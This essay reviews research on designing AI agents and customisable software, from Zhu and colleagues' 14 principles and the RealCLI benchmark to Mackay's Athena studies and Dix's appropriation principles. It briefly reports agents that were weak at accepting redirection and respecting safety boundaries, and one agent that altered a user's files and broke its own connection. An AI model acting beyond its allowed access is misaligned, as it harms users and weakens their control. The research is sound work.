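Zhu and colleagues write that the evaluators worked independently and then met to resolve disagreements, but in the caption to their scores they describe each rating as one evaluator's. They do not state how many people rated each product or report any measure of agreement.

The averages are consistent with one rating per principle, since ChatGPT's +1.14 is 16 points divided by 14 principles. Changing one rating by one point would move such an average by 0.07. Claude Chat's lead over Claude Code is therefore only about three points in total, and an evaluator who rated Claude Code two points higher on two principles would have reversed it. The order of the bottom four is even less meaningful. ChatGPT's lead over Character.ai is much harder to attribute to small differences in rating, although some of it could reflect a stricter evaluator if different people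 rated the two products.

Evaluators can differ widely. In four experiments, Nielsen and Molich found that individuals spotted only 20% to 51% of the problems in an interface, but the combined findings of three to five people were fairly good. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* cites research in which agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, depending on the study and method.

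Reporting agreement is not difficult. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) used it to test whether OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same answers when it repeated a heuristic evaluation. Its answers on whether a problem existed matched 82% to 85% of the time, but kappa was about 0.5. If observed agreement is 84%, a kappa of 0.5 means that chance would have produced 68%. Exact agreement on severity was 56% to 57%. Ratings from −2 to +2 are more like judgments of severity than yes-or-no answers, so human evaluators may well disagree about them often, and even perfect agreement would not show that the ratings were right.

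### Vagueness and autonomy

Some machine-learning researchers may find the principles too vague to guide technical work. Zhu and colleagues agree that principles alone are not enough, but reply that principles can help define what a technical test should measure. For instance, a test of shared control could check whether users can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect an agent.

*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, based partly on Microsoft's guidelines. It has 101 tasks for agents that operate a computer through typed commands. A scripted user reveals the requirements gradually, changes some of them, and decides whether to authorise risky actions. The researchers score the finished task and check the agent's conduct in 51 types of situation, such as when the user revises a requirement halfway through. They multiply the share of tasks completed by a score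 for collaboration, so an agent cannot make up for ignoring its user by finishing more tasks. With an average like Zhu and colleagues', by contrast, a product can offset a −2 on dependency with a +2 on social cues.

The best of 33 combinations of model and supporting software reached a joint score of 37.6%, but the scoring is strict. An agent that scored 61% on both parts would get a joint score of only 37%. An agent also gets no credit for a type of situation unless it handles every item on the checklist correctly in at least 75% of the tasks where that situation arises. The pattern of weaknesses is more informative than the total. Agents were fairly good at making their work understandable and recovering from failures, but worse at accepting redirection, being candid about risks and limits, and respecting safety boundaries.

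Another objection is that constant human involvement would limit autonomy, which many researchers see as the whole point of agents. Zhu and colleagues reply that the right amount of autonomy depends on the context, and that handing over control or asking for confirmation is part of what makes an agent useful. The results from *RealCLI* offer some support. When Liu and colleagues ran the same tasks without a user, giving agents the complete instructions at the start, overall success rates were about the same as when agents worked with a user.

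### Do findings about older agents still hold?

Many of the 106 papers studied scripted or narrowly specialised agents, but Zhu and colleagues argue that their principles should last because they describe the relationship between a person and an agent, whatever technology the agent uses. They add that the principles become more necessary as agents become more capable.

This is more convincing for some principles than for others. Principle 12, on shared repair, rests mainly on a 2022 study by Foosherian and colleagues, which looked at chatbots that failed to understand a user's phrasing. Users liked it best when they and the chatbot both adapted. Current models rarely have trouble with phrasing, and it is unclear whether people would feel the same about helping to repair a database that an agent had damaged.

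More recent evidence supports setting expectations and sharing control. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Participants generally succeeded, as the researchers had chosen simple tasks. But the agents' abilities did not match participants' expectations, their messages were overwhelming, and the agents did not accommodate different ways of working together. The participants were new to agents and the products have changed since, so these problems may be smaller now.

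### What the principles leave out

None of the 14 principles is about customisation. Under principle 4, users can override an agent or adjust its initiative, but the effect need not last. Under principle 8, which favours personalisation, designers should track how users behave instead of relying on the preferences they stated at the start, because these often differ from behaviour and drift over time.

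That is sensible for answers to a sign-up questionnaire, but riskier for a standing instruction. An instructor who has asked for short answers may often ask follow-up questions, and an agent could wrongly infer that they now want longer answers. Agents are still poor at keeping up with changing preferences. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users whose preferences change, the best of five models achieved a perfect outcome less than 30% of the time.

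The principles do not cover unforeseen use either, and principle 3 may work against it. Telling people at the start whether an agent is an assistant or a companion helps prevent misunderstandings, but they may later want it for something else. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of chatbot personalities, found that people give a chatbot different roles in different contexts, and advises designers to expect those roles to change. Zhu and colleagues' evaluation has a similar limit, because the evaluators used each product's purpose to decide which principles applied. If people asked a finance agent for relationship advice, the evaluators would still assess it as a finance agent.

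The literature search helps to explain these gaps. It included only papers with both "agent" and "design" in the title, or with "human-agent". *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) cites two ACM conference papers whose titles don't qualify, *CloChat* (2024), on how people customise chatbot personas, and *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025). Xiao and Shen also worked on the 14 principles, so the team included people who knew this research. The search also excluded anything published before 2019, on the assumption that earlier guidelines had already absorbed it. But Microsoft's list has no guideline on unplanned uses, so older research on appropriation, such as Robinson's 1993 factory study, is missing from both the list and the search. The principles' omission of customisation and appropriation is therefore not evidence that they are unimportant.

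### Guidance that does cover customisation

Other recent guidance for agents varies widely. The *Agent Interaction Guidelines* from Linear, a company that makes project-management software, contain six rules, none of them on customisation. One rule requires agents to disclose that they are agents, an idea that Microsoft's researchers dropped in 2019 as too specific.

Microsoft's *UX design for agents* makes the broadest recommendation on customisation, that people be able to customise an agent's settings, knowledge, tools, and connections with people and other agents. This goes beyond guideline 17 on global controls because giving an agent a new tool changes what it can do, which would count as deep customisation.

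*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues at Meta, 2025) ranks agents' ability to personalise in four tiers, with customisation as the lowest. In that tier, the agent follows written preferences supplied by users or other systems. In the next three, it infers preferences within a session, infers them across sessions, and predicts what the user will want next. The tiers are cumulative, so an agent in the top one must still accept written preferences. This is a reasonable ranking of technical difficulty, but it would be a poor ranking of value to users. Someone who has just thought of a new use for an agent may want something their past behaviour does not predict, so telling the agent directly may work better.

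*Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) presents eight principles with measurable criteria, developed at the software company SAP. One criterion is that people can add specialised agents to a task or remove them. In a survey of 22 professionals, 95% selected this as a top criterion for an agent that acts as a collaborative partner, but only 15% put collaborative partnership among their three most important principles. Human control ranked first among the principles.

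Paimann and colleagues then tested three forms of control on 107 people who used AI at work. Participants repeatedly chose between mock-up screens of an agent that helped to load trucks. Detailed information about the agent's progress, reasoning and data sources made them 38 percentage points more likely to choose a screen, and a warning about low-confidence recommendations made them 22 points more likely. A button to pause or stop the agent added only 5 points, which was not quite statistically significant. This result does not show that designers can omit the button, because people may care much more about it when an agent is about to send a truck to the wrong city than when they are comparing pictures.

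Users also need to know whether a customisation will work. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customise AI for social use, recommends telling users what they can change in a system and what the provider has fixed. It also advises designers to treat customisation as ongoing, since people's needs change.

Feng and colleagues found a less visible limit when they inspected the code of twelve open-source projects for building agents. Some projects enforced restrictions, such as when the agent may message its user, in ordinary program code, while others only gave the model written instructions, which it might not follow. Users could not tell the difference from talking to the agent. One of the study's ten interviewees switched her agent to read-only access after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Feng and colleagues recommend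 that developers provide such enforceable settings from the beginning, including for people who cannot program. Six of the interviewees had no programming experience before they started building or modifying their agents.

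## Who customises software and why: the MIT Project Athena study

Customisation options help only the people who use them. *Users and Customizable Software* (Mackay, 1990), a doctoral thesis at MIT, reported two field studies of who customises software and why. The programs studied are long obsolete, but researchers still cite the reasons people gave.

### An email sorter that people used for filing

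MIT researchers built the Information Lens in the 1980s to help people cope with too much email. Users wrote rules such as "if the message is from this person, move it to that folder". The program applied the rules to new mail before they read it, so that important messages would stand out. Mackay studied its use at a corporate research laboratory where people received 30 to 35 messages a day.

Some people there did not want software to handle mail they had not yet seen. One user found a debugging feature that ran the rules on any folder, and used it to file messages after reading them. Others joined the study when they heard about this. Mackay followed ten people from one version of the program to the next. At first, five sorted their mail before reading it and five afterwards. The new version supported both methods, and seven of the ten used both.

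Mackay calls this process co-adaptation. People adapt to a technology and also adapt it to their own needs, and each change influences the next. Filing after reading was an unforeseen use, and the program's specification did not support it until users showed they wanted it.

The study also shows why counting rules would be a misleading way to judge the program. One man had seven rules for filing his mail. Hurrying before a long trip, he replaced them with two, one to pick out messages addressed to him personally and another to forward conference mail to his assistant. He said these two "changed my life". A programmer who subscribed to 46 mailing lists used the program to identify the useless ones, left them, and then stopped using the program because he no longer needed it.

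### The Athena study

Project Athena was an eight-year, $100 million experiment in educational computing at MIT, sponsored by Digital Equipment Corporation and IBM. *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (Mackay, 1991) describes how 51 of the project's staff customised their workstations over four months. They were 10 managers, 5 secretaries, 20 programmers and 16 others, such as trainers and technical writers. They could change fonts, colours, the layout of windows and what each key did, and could create short names for long commands. The system stored these choices in files that people could edit and copy.

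Mackay interviewed each person for about an hour in their office, gave them questionnaires, and collected automatic records of which customisation files they had changed. She asked them to show her the files, explain why they had made each change, and say whether they had got it from someone else. She counted only lasting changes that required no programming.

These were the most common reasons for customising and for not doing so:

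| Reason for customising | Share of staff | Reason for not customising | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed their own repeated actions | 43% | Lack of time | 63% |
| Wanted the old behaviour back after a system change | 43% | Too hard to modify | 33% |
| Something became too annoying | 41% | A system upgrade had broken things | 12% |
| Saw something neat | 39% | Not interested | 12% |
| Something broke | 29% | Poor documentation | 10% |

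People named these reasons without a list to choose from, so the figures probably understate how common each one was. But the staff went through a major software upgrade during the study, which probably made restoring old behaviour more common than usual. The meaning of the 33% is also unclear, because the paper's table describes the barrier as software that was too hard to modify, while the text describes it as people not knowing how. Simpler software would help with the first problem, but training might be enough for the second.

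### The trade-off between customising and working

Customising software takes time away from work, and the benefit comes later, if at all. Mackay gives herself as an example. Three or four times an hour while writing, she accidentally pressed a key combination that put her text editor into the wrong mode. She could undo this with one command, so she put off fixing the cause, which she expected to take an hour or two. When she finally tried, she couldn't find the right command in the manual, and she ended up with only half the editor's window working.

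Suppose she lost ten seconds to each slip and made four slips an hour. A fix would save her 40 seconds per hour of writing, so if it took an hour to make, she would recover that time after 90 hours of writing. If the attempt had only a 50% chance of working, she would need to expect 180 hours of writing to justify it, so leaving the problem alone was quite reasonable.

The right decision also depends on timing. In another of Mackay's examples, someone has to finish a report by 5 pm and could save 20 minutes by automating part of the work. But she gains nothing by handing it in at 4:30, and if the automation fails she may not finish at all. When people at Athena cited lack of time, they often meant that they would not risk losing an unknown amount of it. Mackay concluded that they "satisfice", or settle for something good enough instead of looking for the best.

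A user can write a standing instruction to an AI assistant in much less than an hour, without reading a manual. But they still have to find out whether the instruction works and whether it makes other answers worse, so lack of time will probably remain a barrier, though a smaller one.

### Many people customise little

In *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software*, also about the Athena staff, Mackay (1990) reported that 78% had made some customisations but only 11% had customised their systems thoroughly, all of them current or former programmers. Later authors sometimes cite Mackay as having shown that most people do not customise, which does not match these figures.

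Technical skill alone does not explain who customised. The younger systems programmers customised constantly, but the most senior ones, who could have changed anything they liked, did very little. They had lived through many system changes and were no longer interested in playing with the software. One secretary also changed almost nothing, although she would have preferred white windows to her black ones. She did not know that she could choose her window manager, the program that controls how windows look and behave. A manager who set up her windows by hand every day knew about the options and wanted to use them, but never found the time.

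Usage logs would show few customisations for all these people, but only the senior programmers seem to have had roughly what they wanted.

### Customisation often keeps things as they were

During the study, the upgrade gave 40 of the 51 staff a new window manager. Mackay found that 31 of them kept their old way of working, either by making the new program imitate the old one or by refusing to use it. One wrote of the new program, "I hunt it down and kill it with extreme prejudice". All 31 had customised their software before, while the nine who learned the new program had not.

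A burst of customisation after an update can therefore mean that people dislike the update. It can also show how much they valued the earlier version, as with the users who had built routines around GPT-4o. Either way, it would be a mistake to count it in favour of the new version.

Some customisations did improve on what people had before. Most staff said the most important ones turned a repeated sequence of actions into a single command. A few were inventive. One programmer, who sometimes napped in his office, made an alarm clock by having the Athena messaging program send him 500 messages in quick succession, each with a beep. He used only the program's customisation settings, so the alarm clock was both a customisation and an unforeseen use.

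Students found another use for the same program, which its developers had designed for announcements such as a file server going down. They created a list where anyone logged in late at night could ask for help and other students could answer. The official consultants started answering there too, because it reduced the load on their own service. This appropriation was more valuable than most of the customisations in the study, but it would barely show up in a count of changed settings.

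### A few people customise for everyone else

Everyone in the Athena study had borrowed at least some of their customisation files from other people. Borrowing saved time and reduced the risk of breaking something, since a colleague had already tested the file. Newcomers borrowed the most and often kept habits that suited someone else.

Many of the files originally came from systems programmers, who experimented with new software and left their files open for others to copy. These files were often too complicated for other staff. Mackay found that most groups also had a local expert, whom she calls a translator, who asked colleagues what they needed and made simpler files for them. Few translators were trained programmers. The video group's translator gave up the role when someone else in the group showed an interest in it, saying "we don't need two people to do it".

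Local experts can also spread mistakes. One manager found errors in the files that an expert had given her staff and told them to ignore his contributions, but nobody told him. At the laboratory that used the Information Lens, one man copied a colleague's entire set of almost 100 rules. They did not suit him, and he stopped using the program for months.

This makes counts of customisations per person hard to interpret. Someone who copies a file with thirty settings has made one decision, and may not know what most of the settings do. The expert who wrote the file may have no more customisations than the people who copied it, even though the whole group depends on the expert's work. Evaluators should therefore record where a customisation came from and look at groups as well as individuals. The same applies to the instruction files that teams now share for AI coding tools.

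People also share customisations with strangers. Haraty and colleagues interviewed 20 people who published customisations online for four programs, including the game Minecraft and the automation service IFTTT. Minecraft players had created packs of modifications that worked together, so others did not have to resolve conflicts between them. But people who publish online usually don't know who will use their work, and may not want to help those users. One IFTTT user described sharing as "just kind of a throw it out there".

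### What later studies found

Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996), in *User Customization of a Word Processor*, studied 101 WordPerfect users across the United States. They told participants the study was about word processing in general. After 28 days they copied each person's settings and compared them with the defaults. They found that 92% had customised something, with an average of 9.1 changes.

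Whether participants customised a feature depended largely on how easy it was to change. The row of buttons at the top of the screen was simple to rearrange, and 77% of participants had customised it, but only 4% had changed the menus. As Page and colleagues point out, 44% had removed default buttons, which suggests that the designers could have chosen better ones.

People who used WordPerfect more also customised it more. Page and colleagues took this as evidence against Mackay's view that people are too busy to customise, but the two findings are compatible. Heavy users may be just as short of time and still find customising worthwhile, because someone who uses a command fifty times a day gains much more from a shortcut than someone who uses it once.

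*Triggering Triggers and Burying Barriers to Customizing Software* (Banovic, Chevalier and colleagues, 2012) tested this kind of decision in a laboratory. Its 64 participants copied grids of coloured shapes by choosing commands from a menu, which took about 3.2 seconds per command. They could instead add commands to a palette and use them from there in about 1.4 seconds, but adding each command meant a ten-second wait. A command therefore had to be used six times to make up for the wait, not counting the time spent in the dialogue box. The most common commands came up 12 times in each of 12 rounds.

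The researchers divided participants into four groups of 16. One group received only a general reminder that customisation was possible. A second practised customising beforehand, a third received suggestions of commands to add, and the fourth was told that a friend had already added those commands. The fourth group received the same messages regardless of what the friend had actually done.

Of the 16 people who had only the reminder, 8 never customised, although it would clearly have saved them time. In the other three groups combined, 38 of 48 people customised, but the differences between groups in the number who customised were not statistically significant. People who had practised started customising significantly earlier than those who had only the reminder. Practice may also have encouraged some pointless customisation. Of the six people who added a command that the task required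 only twice, four had practised.

People who customised finished in about 39 minutes on average, compared with 49 minutes for those who did not. The difference cannot all be credited to customisation, because they chose whether to customise, and more experienced computer users may have been faster anyway. In the group that received only the reminder, 6 of the 8 experienced users customised, compared with 2 of the 8 others.

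The reported rates vary mostly because the studies counted different things:

| Source | People | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackay | 51 Athena staff | Any customisation | 78% |
| Mackay | 51 Athena staff | Thorough customisation | 11% |
| Page and colleagues | 101 WordPerfect users | Any change from the defaults | 92% |
| Page and colleagues | 101 WordPerfect users | Recording a new macro (an automated sequence of actions) during the study | 16% |
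| Banovic and colleagues | 64 people in a laboratory | Adding a command to the palette | 72% |
| Haraty and colleagues, citing earlier work | Firefox users | Installing an add-on | 85% |

Large majorities of people make small changes or install what others have made, but few build something new for themselves. A customisation rate for an AI tool would be uninformative unless it distinguished between changing the assistant's tone, copying a colleague's instructions and writing new ones.

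### Should the person or the machine do the adapting?

If people lack the time to customise software, AI could do it for them. Mackay, now a research director at the French computing institute Inria, debates this idea in *Computer in the Loop* (2026), an interview in a newsletter about adaptive software. The interviewer's company, Sky Valley Ambient Computing, builds infrastructure for software that changes to suit each user. They agree that software should keep adapting after its release, but Mackay wants people to adapt it with the computer's help, while the interviewer expects the machine to take the lead more and more often.

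The interviewer argues for automatic adaptation from the barriers that Mackay found. Most users will never ask for changes, so the realistic alternative is a default that suits nobody in particular. Another essay in the newsletter, *The Computer For The 21st Century, Revisited*, adds that AI has made software so cheap to produce that developers can now consider what is best for each individual. The company's first product, Differ, records clicks and repeated sequences of actions. According to AI Engineer's company profile, *Sky Valley Ambient Computing*, an AI agent then proposes changes and explains why, within limits the developers set.

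Mackay's email study offers some support for this approach. People often wrongly predicted how they would use the Information Lens, and none could accurately estimate how many mailing lists they were on. Software that records what people do could avoid some of these errors. But the right rule depended on circumstances the software could not detect, such as whether someone was busy or had just returned from holiday. This was one reason people liked being able to run their rules by hand.

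Mackay also objects to relying on a chat box for customisation. People who ask the same question in three ways can get three different answers without knowing why. She argues that people are much better at manipulating objects than at describing what they want and then checking whether a machine has produced it. She would prefer software made of reusable tools, such as a digital paintbrush that users can keep, modify and give to others.

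She also cites a study that pooled about a hundred experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and they tended to do best when the person was better at the task than the AI. This is only indirect evidence about adapting software. Users generally know more about their own work, but an AI system may have more information about what the software can do, so it is unclear which would be better at adapting it.

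Her argument about groups is more relevant. Air traffic controllers who join a new team drop their personal habits and adopt the team's, because their colleagues need to understand what they are doing. If software gave everyone a different screen, it would be harder for people to help one another and for local experts to pass on what they knew. A machine could avoid this by adapting the software for a whole team, but it would need information about which differences the team could tolerate.

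The interviewer thinks Mackay would accept software that changes while people use it if they could see each change, could redirect or reverse it, and became more capable as a result. In *Parasitic or Symbiotic?*, Mackay (2024) argues that users should decide how much to delegate, from handing a task over to keeping full control. The interviewer agrees that people should be able to see and override changes, and that in finance, defence and medicine they should approve them first. The two still disagree, mainly about ordinary software, where the interviewer considers these decisions a chore, while Mackay thinks users should keep making them.

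It also matters who can see the changes. AI Engineer's *Iris ten Teije*, a profile of one of the company's founders, describes safeguards such as reversible changes and a ban on altering payments or logins. It says teams must be able to understand why each change occurred and inspect each customer's version. This lets the software's makers oversee the changes, but does not guarantee that customers can.

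Mackay uses terms from ecology to describe how people and intelligent systems can affect each other:

| Relationship | Effect |
|---|---|
| Symbiosis | Both benefit |
| Commensalism | One benefits and the other is unaffected |
| Parasitism | One benefits at the other's expense |
| Competition | Both lose |

The system's owner is usually the one who benefits alongside the user or at the user's expense. A system that adapts to increase the time people spend on it could serve its owner very well and its users badly. The interviewer replies that people keep using and paying for useful software, so helping users can be the profitable choice. That is often true, but retention, one of the outcomes ten Teije's profile suggests measuring, can also rise because a product is habit-forming or hard to leave.

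Users act deliberately when they edit or reverse a change the system made, so doing so is good evidence of what they want. Leaving a change in place is much weaker evidence. For example, seven of the Athena staff who were dismayed by the new window manager kept it because they did not know they could go back.

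## Alan Dix's case for appropriation as a sign of success

The computer scientist Alan Dix argues in *Designing for Appropriation* (2007) that improvised uses show that people have made a technology their own. By this reasoning, when people used the Information Lens to file mail they had already read, it would be a sign of success rather than evidence that its designers had misjudged what users needed. Researchers had already described appropriation many times, but Dix had found little practical advice to give students. The paper proposes seven principles for designers who want to make such uses easier.

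### The argument

Dix begins with everyday objects. People open paint tins with screwdrivers and prop doors open with heavy textbooks. They also repurpose software. For example, they email themselves a link instead of bookmarking it, or email a file to a colleague at the next desk instead of setting up a shared folder.

The same word processor runs in offices, in homes and on laptops in trains, and however well its designers plan, they cannot understand all these settings or anticipate every task. Even if they met every need of one team in one office, those needs would shift as new people joined, the business changed and the team installed other software.

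People who adapt a tool also come to feel that it is theirs. They feel in control, and often proudly show others how they use it. Dix therefore sees improvised use as a sign that people understand the tool and are comfortable enough with it to use it in their own way, not that the designer forgot something.

Designers cannot foresee everything, which is a good reason to make tools adaptable. But it does not make adaptation a sign of a good tool, since people also improvise with bad tools that their employers make them use. Dix's conclusion that adaptation is a sign of success depends on his claim about understanding. That claim is plausible for a screwdriver, because anyone who tries it on a paint tin can see whether the lid comes off. It is much less plausible for the instructor with the suspicious essays, because an AI assistant can give a fluent answer whether or not it can do the job.

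Whether a new use is a sign of success also depends on which property of the tool makes that use possible. A textbook can serve as a doorstop because it is heavy, so using it that way is not evidence that anyone has learned from it.

### The seven principles

Some designs clearly make unexpected uses harder, so designers must also be able to make them easier, although Dix admits that designing for the unexpected sounds contradictory.

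The first principle, *allow interpretation*, is to leave some elements without a fixed meaning. A Mac lets people colour their files but assigns no meaning to the colours, so one person can use red for urgent files and another for files with a problem.

*Provide visibility* means showing people how a system works so they can predict the effects of their actions. The signal bars on a mobile phone show a technical detail that designers could have hidden, and people use them to find better reception. Usability experts already recommend showing a system's status, but they usually mean the information relevant to the intended task. Someone with a different task may need information that the designers thought irrelevant.

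*Expose intentions* means explaining what a rule is for. Dix imagines a work group with a slow login, where one person logs in each morning and everyone shares the session. This may be fine if the login is for security and nobody leaves the machine unattended, but it defeats the purpose if the login is meant to load each person's own settings. People who know the purpose can choose a shortcut that still serves it. Designers who have to state the purpose may also think of something better, such as a single secure login with a quick way to switch users.

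*Support not control* means giving people the functions they need for a task without forcing them through fixed steps. A program can still have a wizard for common jobs, as long as people can also use the basic tools behind it. *Plugability and configuration* means letting people connect parts in their own ways. Automator, a Mac program, lets them chain actions from different applications, for instance to tint a set of photos sepia and email them to friends.

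The guideline *encourage sharing* matters because few people ever write scripts, even easy ones. Dix suggests a "tips" button for attaching users' favourite tricks to a program's functions. Yahoo! Pipes, a service for combining web feeds, went further by letting people see how someone else's creation worked, copy it and adapt it. Such sharing would help the local experts whom Mackay found at Project Athena.

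The last principle, *learn from appropriation*, is to redesign a product around the uses people have found for it. A manufacturer who notices which screwdrivers people keep for opening paint tins could make a proper paint-tin opener. Product makers call the needs they discover this way "latent demand".

### OnCue, where a clever trick was also a missing feature

Dix illustrates the last principle with onCue, a desktop program from the dot-com years. Whenever someone copied text, onCue guessed what kind of text it was and offered suitable services, such as a phone directory for a name. When one enthusiastic early user wanted to look up a name that was not in any document, he would open a blank document, type the name and copy it so that onCue would offer its suggestions.

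The designers had not foreseen this, although Dix writes that it seems obvious in retrospect. In the next version, clicking onCue's icon opened a small box for typing.

The user's trick was evidence both that onCue was valuable and that it had a defect. If the blank document added 20 seconds to each lookup, a lookup with onCue must have been worth at least that much extra work to him, because he kept using it. But the designers could have spared him those 20 seconds, as they later did. An evaluator can separate the value from the defect by asking what the user would lose without the tool, and then which steps the designers could remove without the user missing them.

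The redesign also shows that counting unforeseen uses can be a misleading measure. Looking up typed text was an unforeseen use in the first version, but the second version was designed for it, so the count would have fallen just when the product improved.

Users do not always report such defects. This user did not consider the procedure a major problem, partly because he was proud of having thought of it, and Dix's team learned about it only by interviewing him. Other people may have wanted to look up a name, seen no way to do it and used something else. An evaluator who studied only successful improvisations would miss them.

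### The online shop's status flags

The other case is a small online shop that sold books and other things. It did not charge customers until the book administrator had confirmed that all their books were in stock. A few months after the launch, she asked for a way to mark incomplete orders, partly so that finance staff could spot them.

The designers added a choice of icons, including stars and a question mark, and a field for notes, although a simple "incomplete" flag would have been enough. They deliberately left the purpose of both open, following the principles of allowing interpretation and supporting without controlling.

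At first, the notes on these orders just recorded that a book was out of stock. Later, such orders had their own icon and the missing book's title in the notes, so the list of orders also showed which books to reorder. This would not have been possible with a plain flag.

Dix considers the design clearly successful. It did make a new use possible, but because of staff turnover nobody could ask the people involved whether they were delighted with their reordering list or were making do because the shop's software did not provide one. The case also does not show whether the list saved time or led to fewer missing books.

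### The appropriation cycle

The idea that users finish a design comes partly from researchers in Melbourne. In *Identity, Power And Fragmentation in Cyberspace*, Carroll, Howard and colleagues (2001) studied how people aged 16 to 22 used mobile phones and the internet. They distinguished the technology as designed from the technology in use, which is what people turn it into. Some people never take an interest in a new technology (non-appropriation). Others explore it and either fit it into their lives (appropriation) or give it up (disappropriation), which can happen even after it has become routine.

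Carroll (2004), in *Completing Design in Use*, turned this into a cycle. Designers supply a product that people can adapt, users complete the design by adapting it, and designers use what they learn in the next version. Carroll argues for this cycle because people often cannot describe their needs in advance but reveal them by what they do. This takes time. At the software company Novell, experience with customer-management systems suggested delivering the core functions quickly, then giving staff up to six months with them before asking what they wanted next.

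The Melbourne researchers also found that first impressions were a poor guide to later use. In *From Adoption to Use* (2003), Carroll, Howard and colleagues gave 30 young Australians an internet-enabled phone for a month and paid for their calls and data. Most were enthusiastic at first, and one said "I am hooked". Over the month, internet use fell for almost everyone, and a few people stopped using the phone altogether. The phone could not text other networks. Participants had expected to make free calls instead, but many ended up carrying their old phones too and paying to send texts.

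This supports Dix up to a point, since what people do with a tool over weeks is better evidence of its value than whether they like it on the first day. But the Melbourne researchers count a technology as appropriated once people have fitted it into their lives, even if they use it exactly as its designers intended, so appropriation in their sense is a sign of success almost by definition. Dix's examples are mostly unplanned uses, and the claim that these are a sign of success could easily be false.

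The phone study contains a counterexample. Some participants used the speakerphone for a prank, letting three other people listen to an intimate conversation without the person on the other end knowing. The researchers noted that the designers had presumably not intended this. The use was popular, but it involved one feature of a phone that had disappointed many users, so it was weak evidence that the phone as a whole was a success.

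Salovaara and Tamminen, in *Acceptance or appropriation?*, are closer to Dix. They hold that unplanned use can be a sign of good design because it shows that a product has gained new users and settings. They also criticise questionnaires that ask whether a product is useful without asking what for. Tamminen interviewed 18 users of a team-coaching program. Some judged it by how well it helped them argue with their managers for changes at work, which a usefulness score would not have revealed.

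### What Placeless Documents adds

Dix also draws on Dourish, who helped build a system called Placeless Documents at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. People gave each document any labels they liked, such as "draft" or "due August 12", instead of putting it in a single folder. The developers used the system daily for about two years.

They also built a prototype called Macadam for an organisation designing a bridge. Its engineers had to file every document under an official scheme whose categories often did not fit. One engineer decided to file a document under "Drainage" while admitting it did not belong there. Groups wrote their own conventions on printed copies of the scheme. These conventions helped the groups, but not the people in another building who might need the documents years later.

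Macadam stored each group's changes as a layer on top of the official scheme, which people could switch on to see the group's categories or off to see the standard ones. The online shop's flags had no such layer, so a new administrator or someone in finance might not have known what an icon meant. Letting people interpret things in their own way can make it harder for them to work together, unless the designers also keep a shared version available.

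Another prototype, Bernoulli, attached small pieces of code to documents to track them as they passed from person to person. Users could combine these pieces with others. But opening or saving a document could then run code that the user did not know about, which made the results harder to predict. Dix recommends both plugability and visibility, but Dourish's experience shows that more of one can mean less of the other.

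Later theoretical work distinguishes the artefact that designers make from the instrument it becomes when users find a use for it. One artefact can become several instruments, and these change as people's work and other tools change, so no redesign completes the cycle for good. The distinction is also a reason not to read too much into a single adaptation, because the person may simply be preserving an old habit, as many of the Athena staff were.

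### Who benefits, and when appropriation is unwelcome

People sometimes deliberately defeat a tool's purpose when they appropriate it. Dix recalls people who avoided the charge for a payphone call by agreeing that two rings followed by a hang-up meant they were ready to be collected. They saved money at the phone company's expense, and Dix remarks that whether this is an advantage depends on who you are.

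Dix also describes a salesman who enters a false order and later withdraws it, to keep stock available for a loyal customer. This breaks the ordering system's rules but may still serve the company's aim of selling as much as possible. It could also stop another customer from buying something that is on the shelf. An evaluator who interviewed only the salesman would record a clever and successful use. In the payphone example and the speakerphone prank too, the people who lost out were not the ones using the tool in a new way, so asking users whether they are satisfied is not enough.

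Appropriation is not always desirable, even when nobody is trying to cheat, and a specialised tool is not worse for having no unplanned uses. An espresso machine does one thing very well, and Dix sees no reason to make it do more. Carroll makes a similar exception for cash machines, as do Salovaara and Tamminen.

People may need to follow the design of a safety-critical system exactly. Dix warns that they will still bypass controls whose purpose they do not understand, and gives Chernobyl as an example. Explaining the intentions behind a system is therefore especially important when improvisation would be dangerous.

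Dix intends the principles to encourage reflection and says explicitly that they are not a checklist. Averaging scores for all seven, as Zhu and colleagues did with their own principles for AI agents, would misuse them. A cash machine, for example, would get a low score because of the design choices that suit it to its job.

Dix also admits that design principles are hard to validate, and considers simple after-the-fact evaluation unsound. *An Explorative Analysis of User Evaluation Studies in Information Visualisation* (Ellis and Dix, 2006), which he cites, examines why visualisation software is so difficult to evaluate. Once a design has succeeded, it is easy to find a principle it followed. The onCue case has this weakness, and Dix calls it a post hoc analysis. The shop is a better test because its designers chose the principles first, but there was no similar shop with a plain "incomplete"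 flag for comparison.

### The principles applied to a chatbot

A general chatbot seems ideal for appropriation, because people can type any request into it. But an empty text box meets some of the principles much better than others:

| Principle | What the text box provides by itself | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow interpretation | People can invent their own categories, such as "red" for students who need help | The model interprets these too, and may misunderstand them |
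| Provide visibility | Very little | Signs of what influenced an answer and how reliable it is |
| Expose intentions | People can ask why a rule exists | A dependable answer from the maker |
| Support not control | People can ask for any step in any order | Ways to change a result directly, without describing the change |
| Plugability and configuration | People can paste text in and out, and write instructions | Connections to their files and other software |
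| Encourage sharing | People can send a prompt to a colleague | A place to publish prompts along with the settings they depend on |
| Learn from appropriation | People state what they want in words | Someone at the company who studies these requests, with suitable privacy protection |

The text box does best on supporting without controlling. It does worst on visibility, partly because the user's text is only one influence on an answer. Companies also give their chatbots a system prompt, standing instructions that take precedence over what users type. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) report in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that most companies keep these prompts confidential and that most platforms instruct their models to conceal them. Users can write lasting instructions of their own, but these rank below the company's.

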